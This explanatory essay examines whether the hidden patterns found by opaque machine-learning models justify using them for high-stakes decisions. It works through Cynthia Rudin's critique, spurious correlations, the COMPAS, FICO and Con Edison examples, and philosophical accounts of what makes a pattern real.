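# Do hidden patterns in data justify opaque models? Rudin's critique and the case that deep learning finds real structure

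## What is the dispute about?

A machine-learning model is a rule for prediction that a computer works out from examples, rather than one that a person writes. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of cancer from a scan, banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested. Some of the most powerful models, especially deep neural networks, pass each input through so many layers of arithmetic that nobody can follow how they arrive at an answer. People who defend using these opaque models for serious decisions often argue that the models pick up patterns in data that human experts and simpler models miss.

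The idea that hidden patterns in data justify opaque models is common enough that Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* opens by summarizing it, to set up a contrast with Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who rejects it. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, answered that a model people can read might well find the same patterns. A more suspicious answer is that the opaque model has picked up an accident of how somebody collected the data. Judging either answer requires knowing something about where a model's patterns come from and how researchers test them.

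### Fitting a model and testing it

Most of the models in the dispute come from supervised learning. A researcher gathers pairs, each with an input and its correct output, or label: a mammogram and whether the woman developed cancer, an email and whether it was spam. The model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers in it, perhaps five in a simple model and millions in a deep network. A training program feeds in the inputs, measures how far the outputs lie from the labels, and shifts the numbers a little in whatever direction shrinks the error, over and over. In symbols, with n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), it looks for the model f that makes the average penalty

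(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where the loss grows with the size of the mistake. Nothing in that quantity refers to the reason an input has its label. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*: training picks up which inputs go with which labels, and no more.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can bring its average error close to zero by memorising the examples. Researchers therefore set some pairs aside before training, usually at random, and score the finished model on them in a held-out test. A good score rules out mere memorising if the held-out pairs are new, but sometimes they are not. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, mentions duplicate records on both sides of the split as a recognised fault. When the held-out pairs are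 new, a good score shows that some regularity connects inputs and labels throughout the source of the data.

It remains an open question why the regularity is there. A random split puts data from the same hospitals, scanners and record-keeping habits in both the training and test sets, so a quirk that helps in training also helps in the test. Lipton gives the example of a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it may label every orange object a basketball. It would score well on held-out photographs from the same set, which contain no other orange objects, but it would mislabel a pumpkin.

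Oh and Jin (2026) describe the general problem in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Suppose one model uses the feature that matters and another uses a proxy for it. If the feature and the proxy both match the label on every available case, the two models make the same predictions and get the same scores, so no check based only on those scores can tell them apart.

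The orange in Lipton's photographs is a *spurious correlation*, an association that helps predict the outcome in the data at hand but does not reflect the relation of interest. When a trained model relies on one, researchers call it a *shortcut*. The fake-news audit follows earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues in defining shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on benchmark data but fail once the data change.

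One common source of such correlations is a *confounder*, a factor tied to both the input and the outcome that makes them go together without a direct link. Shops sell more ice cream on days when more people get sunburnt, because sunshine drives both. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that such confounding still leaves a real association in the data, and treats quirks of dataset construction as a separate and more troubling matter. Ice-cream sales would probably predict sunburn in the next town too, whereas the orange rule fails as soon as somebody else takes the photographs.

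*External validation* means testing a model on data from another place, time, population or instrument. For example, a company that built a spam filter on its own staff's mail would try it on another company's. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call such studies an important but often neglected part of research on medical prediction. Oh and Jin recount a case in which deep networks learned to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays and did well on held-out images, then lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks had relied partly on features that differed between the sources, including the small markers that tell left from right. External validation exposes only patterns that change from one population to the next, so it can't detect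 a stand-in that holds everywhere researchers can look.

Researchers often report performance on these tests as an *AUC* ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a spam filter gives two spam messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine messages 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one spam and one genuine message, the filter ranks three correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.5), for an AUC of 0.75. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model that ranks patients by a hospital's marker can have the same AUC as one that ranks them by their lungs.

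### Black boxes and models people can read

Rudin uses *black box* for both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that their owners keep secret. The face-recognition network that unlocks a phone is a black box because of its complexity; its own engineers could not trace a decision through it by hand. A lender's unpublished credit formula is a black box because of secrecy, even if it is only a sum of points. Rudin counts COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, as the secret kind, since its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company released it. Publishing a network with millions of weights would not make it comprehensible. The argument about hidden patterns concerns complexity, so "black box" below means the complicated kind unless secrecy is mentioned.

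An *interpretable model* is constrained in form so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. One example is a scorecard on which a doctor assigns points for factors such as age and blood pressure, then adds them up to get the patient's risk. A computer can choose the factors and points from data. One method that Rudin describes adds a penalty for the model's size to its training error. With a penalty of 0.01 per term, the program accepts another term only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

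Interpretable models need not be small. Rudin holds that each field needs its own definition of interpretability, and she counts some neural networks as interpretable, including image classifiers that base their predictions on how closely parts of a new picture resemble parts of stored ones. Lipton cautions that a rule list or decision tree can grow so large that a compact neural network is easier to follow. The distinction between readable and unreadable models is therefore somewhat unclear, which matters for any claim that no readable model could do a particular task.

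A *post hoc explanation* is a separate account, made after training, of what a black box seems to do. For example, a bank might refuse a loan based on a black box's output, then use a second, simpler program, built to imitate the black box, to produce the reason "your debts are too high". Rudin observes that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the customer has no way to know whether the reason she was given is one of the wrong ones.

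Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly accurate explanation would not show where the pattern came from, because it describes only the model, not the world. In the X-ray case, the maps of influential image regions showed the left-right markers just as they showed cloudy patches in the lungs. Distinguishing the accidental pattern from signs of disease required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

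### The hidden-pattern argument

Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the argument in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019). She said current models capture visual patterns "so subtle that the human eye may not be able to understand them", and asked whether people should go without the benefit because their eyesight is limited. In Scientific American, the roboticist Hod Lipson compared deep learning to an intelligent alien whose eyes have receptors for a fourth colour and who would struggle to explain to humans what it sees. Krywko (2026), in *AI finds hidden ECG signal that predicts sudden cardiac death risk*, reported a more recent example, a model that uses a routine electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, to flag people at risk. The model also revealed a warning sign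 in the trace.

Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps.

1. The black box predicts better than human experts and readable models do.
2. So it has found something in the data that they have not.
3. What it has found is real: it belongs to the disease, or whatever else the model is about, and would hold if somebody collected the data differently.
4. No readable model could have found it.
5. So there is good reason to accept the black box's opacity.

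The strength of the claim of better prediction (step 1) depends on what the deep model is compared with. Barzilay and the radiologist Constance Lehman built a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years. In a study of mammograms from about 40,000 women, it substantially outperformed the standard method of the time on a test set of about 4,000 of those women. This is good evidence that the network predicts better than the standard method, but it doesn't show how well an interpretable model would have done if built for the same images with the same care.

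If a model predicts better on a clean held-out test, it is fairly safe to infer that it has found something. It is much harder to justify step 3, that what it has found is real, because a real pattern and an accident that runs through the whole data source produce the same held-out score. Step 3 therefore needs another kind of evidence. Step 4 is a claim about models that nobody has yet built, and the usual support for it is that the readable models people happened to try did worse. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that the extra accuracy is worth more than whatever people lose when they cannot read the model.

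### Two replies

One way to deny step 3 is to say that the pattern may be a shortcut. Critics who say this can still accept that the black box predicts better on the available data, that it has found something there, and even that no readable model would have found it.

Rudin replies that a readable model could have found the pattern too. This is an objection to step 4, and it holds even if the pattern is real. She often denies step 1 as well. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that for loan decisions, criminal risk and many medical problems, the data are too noisy to support a complicated model, so simple ones do just as well.

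The replies deny different steps, so both can be true of the same pattern. In an example from Rudin's own work, she helped the New York power company Con Edison predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, and her team handed over a model that depended on the number of neutral cables. She told Quanta Magazine that the company's engineers saw at once that neutral cables did not belong in the model, and a flaw in the database turned out to be responsible. The model had picked up an accidental pattern even though it was readable, but its readability let people who knew about cables notice the problem.

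The two replies also affect each other. Suppose a black box scores well on held-out X-rays partly because it uses the hospital's markers, and a researcher builds an interpretable model that excludes them. Her model may score lower, which would seem to support step 1. But part of the gap would come from the shortcut, which nobody should want an interpretable model to reproduce. A comparison on held-out data from a single source can therefore make a black box look necessary when its advantage comes only from using such shortcuts.

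Both replies need evidence. A pattern may be a shortcut in nearly any model, including readable ones, so this possibility counts against a particular black box only when somebody produces evidence about that model. Likewise, the claim that a readable model could match the black box is unproven until somebody builds such a model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper, notes that building an interpretable model of equal accuracy takes considerable subject-matter expertise.

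### Two questions to keep apart

Whether the pattern is real is a factual question about the thing being studied. Data from new hospitals, deliberate changes to the images, or independent knowledge of the disease can help answer it.

Whether a real pattern justifies an opaque model is a separate question. It depends on other facts, such as how much more accurate the black box is than the best readable model, and also on values. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* describes reliabilism, the position that accuracy matters more than explainability and that doctors should judge a model by the same standards of evidence as any other medical intervention. Eric Topol, who directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute, similarly told Undark that doctors should use a model that holds up in trials that follow patients forward in time, even if they have no idea why it works. *Black Boxes in Black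 Hole Imaging*, however, gives a reason for readable models that applies even when the pattern is real and the prediction is accurate. Someone sentenced by a court or refused parole may have a right to know why, and may deserve assurance that race played no part.

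## What did Rudin say about hidden patterns?

Rudin (2018) first answered the hidden-pattern argument in two sentences of a workshop paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wrote that one reason people prefer black boxes is the belief that they uncover hidden patterns, but that it is "not clear that a transparent model would not also uncover these same patterns". In the better-known 2019 journal version, she gives the point a full paragraph. She suggests that the belief may come from the trouble many scientists have in building interpretable models. She replies that a transparent model "may" uncover the same patterns. If a pattern is strong enough for a black box to predict better by using it, an interpretable model "might" find it too.

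Rudin's reply depends on someone building a model that is flexible enough to fit the data but uses only kinds of pattern its users can read, and she says that building one is the hard part. Her reply therefore casts doubt on the claim that no readable model could match the black box, but doesn't refute it.

Rudin makes stronger claims elsewhere. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) write that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even where the alternative is a deep neural network. Rudin's 2021 talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, ends with the statement that we don't need a black box. The belief that Quanta Magazine describes her as rejecting is also stronger than the one in her paper. It holds that a model people could open and understand would be useless. A single good readable model is enough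 to refute that, but Barzilay's version, that some patterns are too subtle for people to see, is much harder to refute.

### Confounding is a separate charge

Rudin discusses spurious correlation when she writes about companies that profit from secret models, not in the 2019 paragraph. Her example is a chest X-ray study in which a neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images instead of their medical content. She adds that confounding affects a vast number of datasets, especially medical ones, so proprietary medical models can contain serious errors.

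Rudin doesn't claim that the hidden patterns black boxes find are really confounders, though it is easy to merge the two passages into that claim. Her reply about hidden patterns would be odd if she did. If the pattern were an accident, finding it with a readable model too would only make the accident easier to see, as happened with the Con Edison engineers who noticed the neutral cables.

The X-ray case is also better evidence for inspecting models in general than for using readable ones. The researchers found the problem while working with a black box, and Rudin wrote in 2018 that "even an explainable model" would have exposed it.

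### Three rules against 130 factors

Much of Rudin's evidence comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting re-arrest, takes in more than 130 factors. Against it she sets a model built by CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. Using data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for:

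- males aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error.

CORELS penalizes each rule in a list to keep its lists short. Rudin estimates that a laptop might need until the end of the universe to try every possible list, so the program uses theorems to eliminate large numbers of lists without testing them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

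The comparison suggests that the extra factors added little or no accuracy to COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about hidden patterns, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than using machine learning. Rudin also cites studies in which researchers used many machine-learning methods to predict re-arrest, defined in several ways, and found standard and interpretable methods about equally accurate. Those studies are more relevant to hidden patterns, because the standard methods were capable of finding complicated ones.

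Extra factors can also do harm. In her 2021 slides, Rudin supposes that staff enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey, with a 1% chance of error on each. The chance of at least one mistake on a survey is then 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. She gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score.

### The credit contest

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a contest for explainable models of the risk that a borrower will default. FICO supplied data on about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 features for each, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. A team that included Rudin entered a model that people could read in full. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the model.

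The model sorts the 23 features into ten groups of one to four. Within each group, an applicant gets points when a feature crosses certain thresholds. For example, an applicant whose "external risk estimate" is below 63 gets 1.799 points. The model converts each group's points into a probability of default, then converts a weighted sum of these probabilities into the final risk. FICO wanted certain features to push the risk in only one direction, and the team could guarantee this by forbidding negative points.

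Rudin's slides give these results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model by Rudin's team | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best black box on each measure | 73% (boosted decision trees) | 0.80 (two-layer neural network) |
| IBM's six-question model | 71.8% | 0.62 |

In the 2019 paper, Rudin describes this as no difference in performance, which is safer than calling it a win. The team averaged its model's accuracy over five random splits of the data, each with about 2,000 applicants in the test set, and chance alone can shift a score on 2,000 people by about a percentage point. IBM's model won first prize although it was much worse at ranking applicants than the other two, so a model short enough to read can still perform worse than a black box.

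Rudin says the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. In its announcement, FICO describes the task more neutrally, as building models that are both highly accurate and explainable. It says the judges considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to go through. FICO also drew a different lesson from the contest, that complex algorithms can be explainable too.

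Chen and colleagues give a reason for the tie that limits how far the result generalises. Each of the 23 features was already meaningful, so algorithms didn't have to construct their own, and most methods perform about the same on data like that. Much of the pattern-finding had therefore been done before the contest began, and one feature was itself an estimate of the applicant's risk.

The company had seen a similar tie before. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company when it was called Fair Isaac. Hoadley reported in 2001 that he had tried many ways of making his scorecard more complicated without improving its test performance. On the same data, the scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

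### Manholes and dirty data

Rudin says she learned the value of readable models from the Con Edison project, which she joined in 2007. About 1% of Manhattan's manholes had a fire or explosion each year. To predict which ones would, her team used trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the dataset, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Boosting and support vector machines, two methods that can produce very complicated models, did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors.

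Better data did improve the predictions. The team would fit a readable model and show it to the engineers, who pointed out what looked wrong. The team then corrected the data and fitted the model again. The engineers' objection to neutral cables led to one such correction. According to Rudin, the most accurate predictors this process produced were small models with meaningful features. She concludes that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss much of the benefit of readability, because repairing the data can improve accuracy by much more than the difference between algorithms.

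This is a plausible account of how readability can raise accuracy, but it doesn't compare readable and opaque models on the same data. Rudin told Scallan in 2026 that her first attempt with a black box was "a disaster" and that the readable models became far more accurate than the black boxes. By then the readable models had better data. A team could use readable models to clean a dataset and then train a black box on it. Rudin would expect little gain from this on such a noisy problem, but the manhole story doesn't show whether she would be right.

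The engineers were right to suspect neutral cables, which did not fit what they knew about manholes, but a real pattern that nobody knew about might look just as wrong to them at first. A team that dropped every unfamiliar variable without checking would lose real discoveries along with the errors.

### Who has to build the readable model?

Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box would be accountable if such a model turned out to exist. She contrasted this rule with the European Union's data protection law, which calls for an explanation but doesn't make clear whether the explanation has to be accurate or complete.

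The rule would shift the burden of proof. Now, a company can point to its model's accuracy and leave critics to show that a readable model would do as well. Under the rule, the company would have to look for a readable model first. Read strictly, the rule would be impossible to satisfy, because no search can prove that a readable model doesn't exist. In practice, it would probably take effect when an outsider built one, as Rudin's group did for re-arrest. The 2019 paper also proposes a weaker rule that avoids this problem. Organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

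She accepts that the rule has drawbacks. If regulators applied it too broadly, companies might stay out of areas where they could do some good. Interpretable models also take more computation, and many organisations have no analysts who can build them.

Rudin's rule applies only when an interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 paper on quantitative medicine, describes a hypothetical case in which the opaque model performs better. One model for intensive-care patients uses five well-understood variables and catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests, while another uses hundreds of variables in combinations nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. Rudin's rule, as she words it, would not forbid the second model. The paper's first response is that such gaps often come from too little investment in the interpretable model.

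Rudin's 2025 essay gives the example of Leo Breiman, a statistician who mistook the limits of one program for the limits of decision trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Breiman had helped invent CART, a popular program that builds a tree using rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. Newer programs can do that search, often within minutes.

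Anyone can blame a lack of effort when a readable model falls short, so that explanation can't count as evidence until somebody makes the effort and closes the gap. The opposite generalisation is no easier to establish. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a 2021 review, objects that intrinsically readable algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting real-world problems. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had worked on many high-stakes applications and had not yet found one that needed a complete black box. Both are judgements about large and varied sets of problems, so a hospital can't use either to know what to expect from the model it is considering.

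Rudin also distrusts many of the performance gaps that researchers report. She says machine-learning papers are often rejected if they show little or no improvement, so authors have a reason to tune their own method carefully and competing methods badly. The same caution should apply to results from people who favour readable models, including Rudin, whose team was testing its own model against the black boxes in the FICO comparison.

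### Her position in 2025 and 2026

Even in 2018, Rudin made an exception for images, speech and some language tasks, in which a program must build its own features from raw pixels or sound. Rudin and Carlson advise considering a neural network for such raw data. For factors that already mean something, such as age or blood pressure, they recommend trying several methods and choosing the simplest if all perform about equally well.

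In her 2025 essay she draws the line differently, between noisy and non-noisy problems. An outcome is noisy if the inputs do not determine it. For example, two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is a non-noisy problem, since the image determines the answer. Rudin says that extremely complex neural networks now dominate vision and language, which she classes as non-noisy, but have made no progress on many noisy problems. She and her collaborators have a mathematical argument for why the networks can't.

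The two tests usually give the same result. Loan records have meaningful features and noisy outcomes, so a simple model should do well on either test. Photographs of chairs have raw pixels and fixed labels, which favours a neural network on both. But the tests give different results in the medical cases that people cite as evidence of hidden patterns. A mammogram is a grid of raw pixels, and whether the woman develops cancer within five years is a noisy outcome. The same goes for using an electrocardiogram to predict sudden cardiac death. The older test, which looks at the features, favours a neural network in these cases, but a simpler model might do according to the newer test, which looks at noise in the outcome. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, apply their argument mainly to problems with both tabular data and noisy outcomes, so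 it is unclear whether it covers mammograms and electrocardiograms.

Rudin told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that her team's interpretable image networks, which compare new pictures with stored ones, had lost no accuracy on computer-vision benchmarks. She said they were much harder to train than ordinary networks. She therefore accepts that some problems need a complicated model, but not that it has to be a black box.

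Rudin accepts black boxes for some purposes. In her August 2026 interview with Scallan, she said that they are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising or labelling pictures of dogs, and where a person can check the output, as when a human corrects a program's outlines of organs in a medical image. She also said that nobody knows how to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, interpretable because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. She had earlier told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT changed her mind about low-stakes uses, because a language model that people can't interpret is harder to control and more likely to help spread misinformation. Her tolerance for low-stakes black boxes may not extend to chatbots.

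Rudin has not softened her view of high-stakes decisions. In an April 2026 keynote, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she said that where outcomes are uncertain, nothing justifies defaulting to black boxes when interpretable models perform just as well.

### What a tie can prove

In the re-arrest, credit and manhole cases, the opaque methods predicted no better than the readable ones. At least for tables of meaningful features, this is good evidence against step 1 of the hidden-pattern argument, the claim that the black box predicts better. It is not evidence about step 4, the claim that no readable model could find what the black box found, because when the methods tie, there is no sign that the black box found anything extra. The 2019 paragraph, however, is about patterns that do let a black box predict better.

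Rudin and Carlson present a score for predicting seizures in intensive care as a success. An algorithm chose the score's six items and their points from a large collection of possible factors, most of them features of the patient's brain-wave recording. The score is easy to use because neurologists already train to recognise all of its risk factors. But the algorithm could not have chosen a warning sign in the raw recording that nobody had turned into a factor.

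To support her claim that a readable model "might find" the same pattern as a black box, Rudin needs cases in which the black box predicted better at first and a readable model then caught up by using that pattern. The mammography work in her 2026 keynote comes closer to this than her older examples do. Her team found that a black box for predicting breast cancer relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They then built a much simpler model based on that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well.

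## When is a pattern hidden, and when is it real?

People who argue about black boxes use both "hidden" and "real" to mean several different things. Barzilay spoke of patterns too subtle for the human eye. A difference between the left and right breasts that predicts cancer was hidden in a weaker sense, because a radiologist can look for it once someone has pointed it out.

### Hidden from whom?

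A pattern is always hidden from someone or something. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) gives the example of 900 dots printed in rows so that they form five black bars. People see the bars at once because human vision is good at finding edges. But if slightly smudged versions of the same dots are written out as a string of letters and digits, with one character for every four dots, hardly anyone can tell the string from a random one. Whether people see a pattern also depends on what they know. Expert chess players can memorise the board from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, whereas novices find both boards equally hard.

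Someone who says that a black box found a hidden pattern may mean any of four things:

- Nobody had noticed it, although people could see it if they looked.
- Trained experts cannot see it, even when they know that something is there.
- No small model of a given kind can express it, such as a tree with 20 leaves or a short sum of points.
- Nobody can extract it from the data with the computing power available, even if it would be short to write down.

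Barzilay argues that experts can't see some patterns. Rudin replies that a readable model may still be able to express them, and both can be right about the same pattern. For example, a short formula might be able to measure a faint texture in a mammogram that a radiologist can't see.

### Two switches

Many staircases have one light and two switches, one at each end. The light is on when exactly one of the switches is up. Suppose somebody records the positions of the switches and whether the light is on, but gets the light wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations of switch positions are equally common.

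| Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch | Records that say the light is on |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | 10% |
| Up | Down | 90% |
| Down | Up | 90% |
| Up | Up | 10% |

Neither switch alone gives any information about the light. The light is on in half the records where the downstairs switch is up, and in half the records where that switch is down. A researcher who checked one variable at a time would discard both switches.

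A linear model, which gives each switch a weight and adds them up, does no better. Logistic regression on these records gives both switches a weight of zero and predicts a 50% chance for every case. Even the best possible dividing line fits only three of the four combinations, for an accuracy of 70%. A decision tree that splits on one switch and then the other has four leaves, one for each combination, and is right 90% of the time. No model can do better on these records, because the other 10% are mistakes.

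A program may still miss that tree. CART, which Breiman helped invent, adds one question at a time, choosing whichever most improves the predictions. Here, neither question improves them on its own, so the program may stop without adding any. A program that compares whole trees would find the right one immediately, as would a person who looked at the table. Linear models also miss the pattern, though a small tree can capture it.

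### Ten switches

Now suppose that ten switches control the light, and that it is on when an odd number of them are up. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness*, prove that for n switches, a tree with L leaves gets at least

(2ⁿ − L)/2

of the combinations wrong. The reason is easiest to see by following one path through the tree. If the path ends before it has asked about every switch, the leaf at its end covers equal numbers of odd and even combinations, so any single answer is wrong for half of them. Only a leaf that comes after questions about all ten switches is safe, and it covers just one combination. A perfect tree therefore needs 1,024 leaves. A tree with 100 leaves is wrong on at least 462 combinations, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

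Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence, and a small model of another kind can express it. Lyu and colleagues show that a chain of small trees, each passing its answer to the next, can do so with at most 200 parameters. A single tree needs at least 512, even if it may get a quarter of the cases wrong. In effect, each tree in the chain checks one more switch and updates whether the count so far is odd or even, which a person could do too. If the records also had a column for whether the number of raised switches was odd, a tree with two leaves would be enough.

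The claim that "no small model could have found it" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of model and the features available to that model.

### Too expensive to find

Some patterns can be stated briefly but are hard to find. Suppose only ten of 1,000 switches control a light, and nobody knows which ten. If the records were perfect, a computer could treat each one as an equation in odd and even numbers and find the ten switches from little more than 1,000 records. If 10% of the records are wrong, this method fails, because each wrong record adds a false equation. Trying every group of ten would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

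*One Network Fits All?* (2021) shows that if the noisy version of the switch problem is as hard as computer scientists believe, any method for learning decision trees needs time or data that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

A dataset may contain a pattern even if an ordinary deep network finds none. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) describes a proof by Michael Kearns about methods that use the data only through averages. To learn some rules that depend on whether an odd or even number of certain switches are on, these methods need a number of averages that grows exponentially with the total number of switches. The usual ways of training neural networks can work from such averages. The paper adds that gradient training can in principle learn any of these rules, but only with a network specially designed to do the algebra.

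*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence on computing power into a measure of information. It divides the content of a dataset into structure that an observer with a given amount of computing power can learn, which it calls epiplexity, and content that the observer cannot predict. One of its examples is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret number into a long string of digits. Anyone who has the secret number can reproduce the whole string. If the generator is as secure as cryptographers believe, no one else can feasibly distinguish the string from random digits.

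Limited computing power can also make some patterns more worth learning. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to one simple rule, and shapes such as "gliders" emerge and travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rule to every cell. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with limited computing power does better to learn how the shapes behave, and so may learn more structure than the rule contains.

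### Compression

Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Listing the state of the light in 1,000 of the two-switch records takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the rule and the switch positions needs to list only the exceptions, which takes about 470 bits with an efficient code, plus a few more for the rule. If the record-keeper were wrong half the time, the saving would disappear. Dennett would say the pattern had disappeared too, because he thinks it is close to self-contradictory to speak of a pattern that nobody could discern even in principle.

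On this view, a real pattern can be hidden from some observers and visible to others. Dennett says that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that people miss, and that the patterns "would be there all along". This supports Barzilay's side, at least on whether such patterns are possible.

To count as real, a pattern that gives a short description of old data must also carry over to new cases. The philosopher James McAllister identifies both tests, economy of description and projectability, in Dennett's paper. Dennett explains projectability in terms of gambling. People who have found a real pattern can get rich by betting on what comes next, while astrologers have got rich only by selling their patterns to others.

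The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* objects that Dennett considers only a single set of data. If the aim is to reproduce the statistics of many such sets, even pure randomness has a short description, since you can model a coin toss by tossing a coin. Medicine is closer to this case, because a doctor wants to know a patient's risk and doesn't need to encode exactly which past patients fell ill. Dennett partly allows for this by accepting "bar code with 25% noise" as a description when nobody cares which dots are wrong.

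He also imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong less often. Both make money, so both patterns are real. The better one to use depends on how much mistakes cost and how much work the calculations take. Similarly, a neural network could find something real that a scorecard misses, and the scorecard might still be the better choice.

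Compression as a test shows that the data contain a regularity, but not where it came from, because accidental regularities compress data too. In Lipton's photographs, "orange things are basketballs" is a very short rule that is never wrong, and it would correctly predict every new photograph from the same set.

### Stability, causes and relevance

A second test, which the orange rule fails, is whether the pattern holds in other settings. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) quotes Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious if "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past.

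But a pattern that was never an accident can also stop holding. If an electrician rewires the staircase so that only the upstairs switch works, the old rule will be wrong. As Bell and Wang point out, no correlation could survive every conceivable change, so researchers have to choose which changes count. An image classifier might pass a test on pictures from another city and fail one on pictures from another continent.

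In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually one that is not causal. On a popular view of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first also changes the second. The switches pass this test because flipping one changes the light. Dennett adds that such tests need not involve fine physical detail. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by would affect the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering.

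Bell and Wang give a hard case for the causal test. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and brightness are correlated. Holding back the tide would not darken the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, and someone could use the brightness of the night to predict the tides fairly well. A test that required the input to cause the outcome would also rule out most medical signs. For example, cloudy patches on an X-ray are an effect of a lung infection, not its cause.

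The last test is whether the pattern is relevant to the task. Bell and Wang describe a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that shows an angler holding up a fish and is labelled "tench". Since neither "angler" nor "person" is among the 1,000 labels in the ImageNet contest, only the pixels of the fish count as relevant, though many people would say that the picture is mainly of the angler. Other researchers have called flowers a spurious sign of insects because a flower is not part of an insect, but a naturalist looking for insects might consider flowers relevant. Relevance depends on what somebody wants the model to do, so it can't be determined from the data alone.

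No single test sorts all these cases sensibly. The most useful standard for judging black boxes combines two tests. A pattern is *real structure* if it belongs to the thing studied and holds when the circumstances of data collection change. By this standard, the orange rule is spurious because it depended on who took the photographs. The link between tides and moonlight is real because it doesn't depend on who measures them. The staircase rule was also real, because the electrician changed the staircase itself rather than how someone collected data about it.

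### Four meanings of "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers do not agree on a standard. Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, found 713, and drew 200 of them at random. They kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 that other papers often cited. In these 65 papers they found four different grounds for objecting to a correlation:

- relevance: it has no bearing on the task;
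- generalizability: it does not hold in new data;
- human-likeness: a person doing the same task would not use it;
- harmfulness: using it does social or ethical harm.

Bell and Wang found that researchers are often vague about what they mean. This matters because a feature can be acceptable on one ground and objectionable on another. For example, a lot of online abuse targets minority groups, so the correlation between the word "gay" and abusive posts generalizes. But a human moderator would not treat the word itself as abuse, and a filter that relies on it does harm when it removes innocent posts by gay people.

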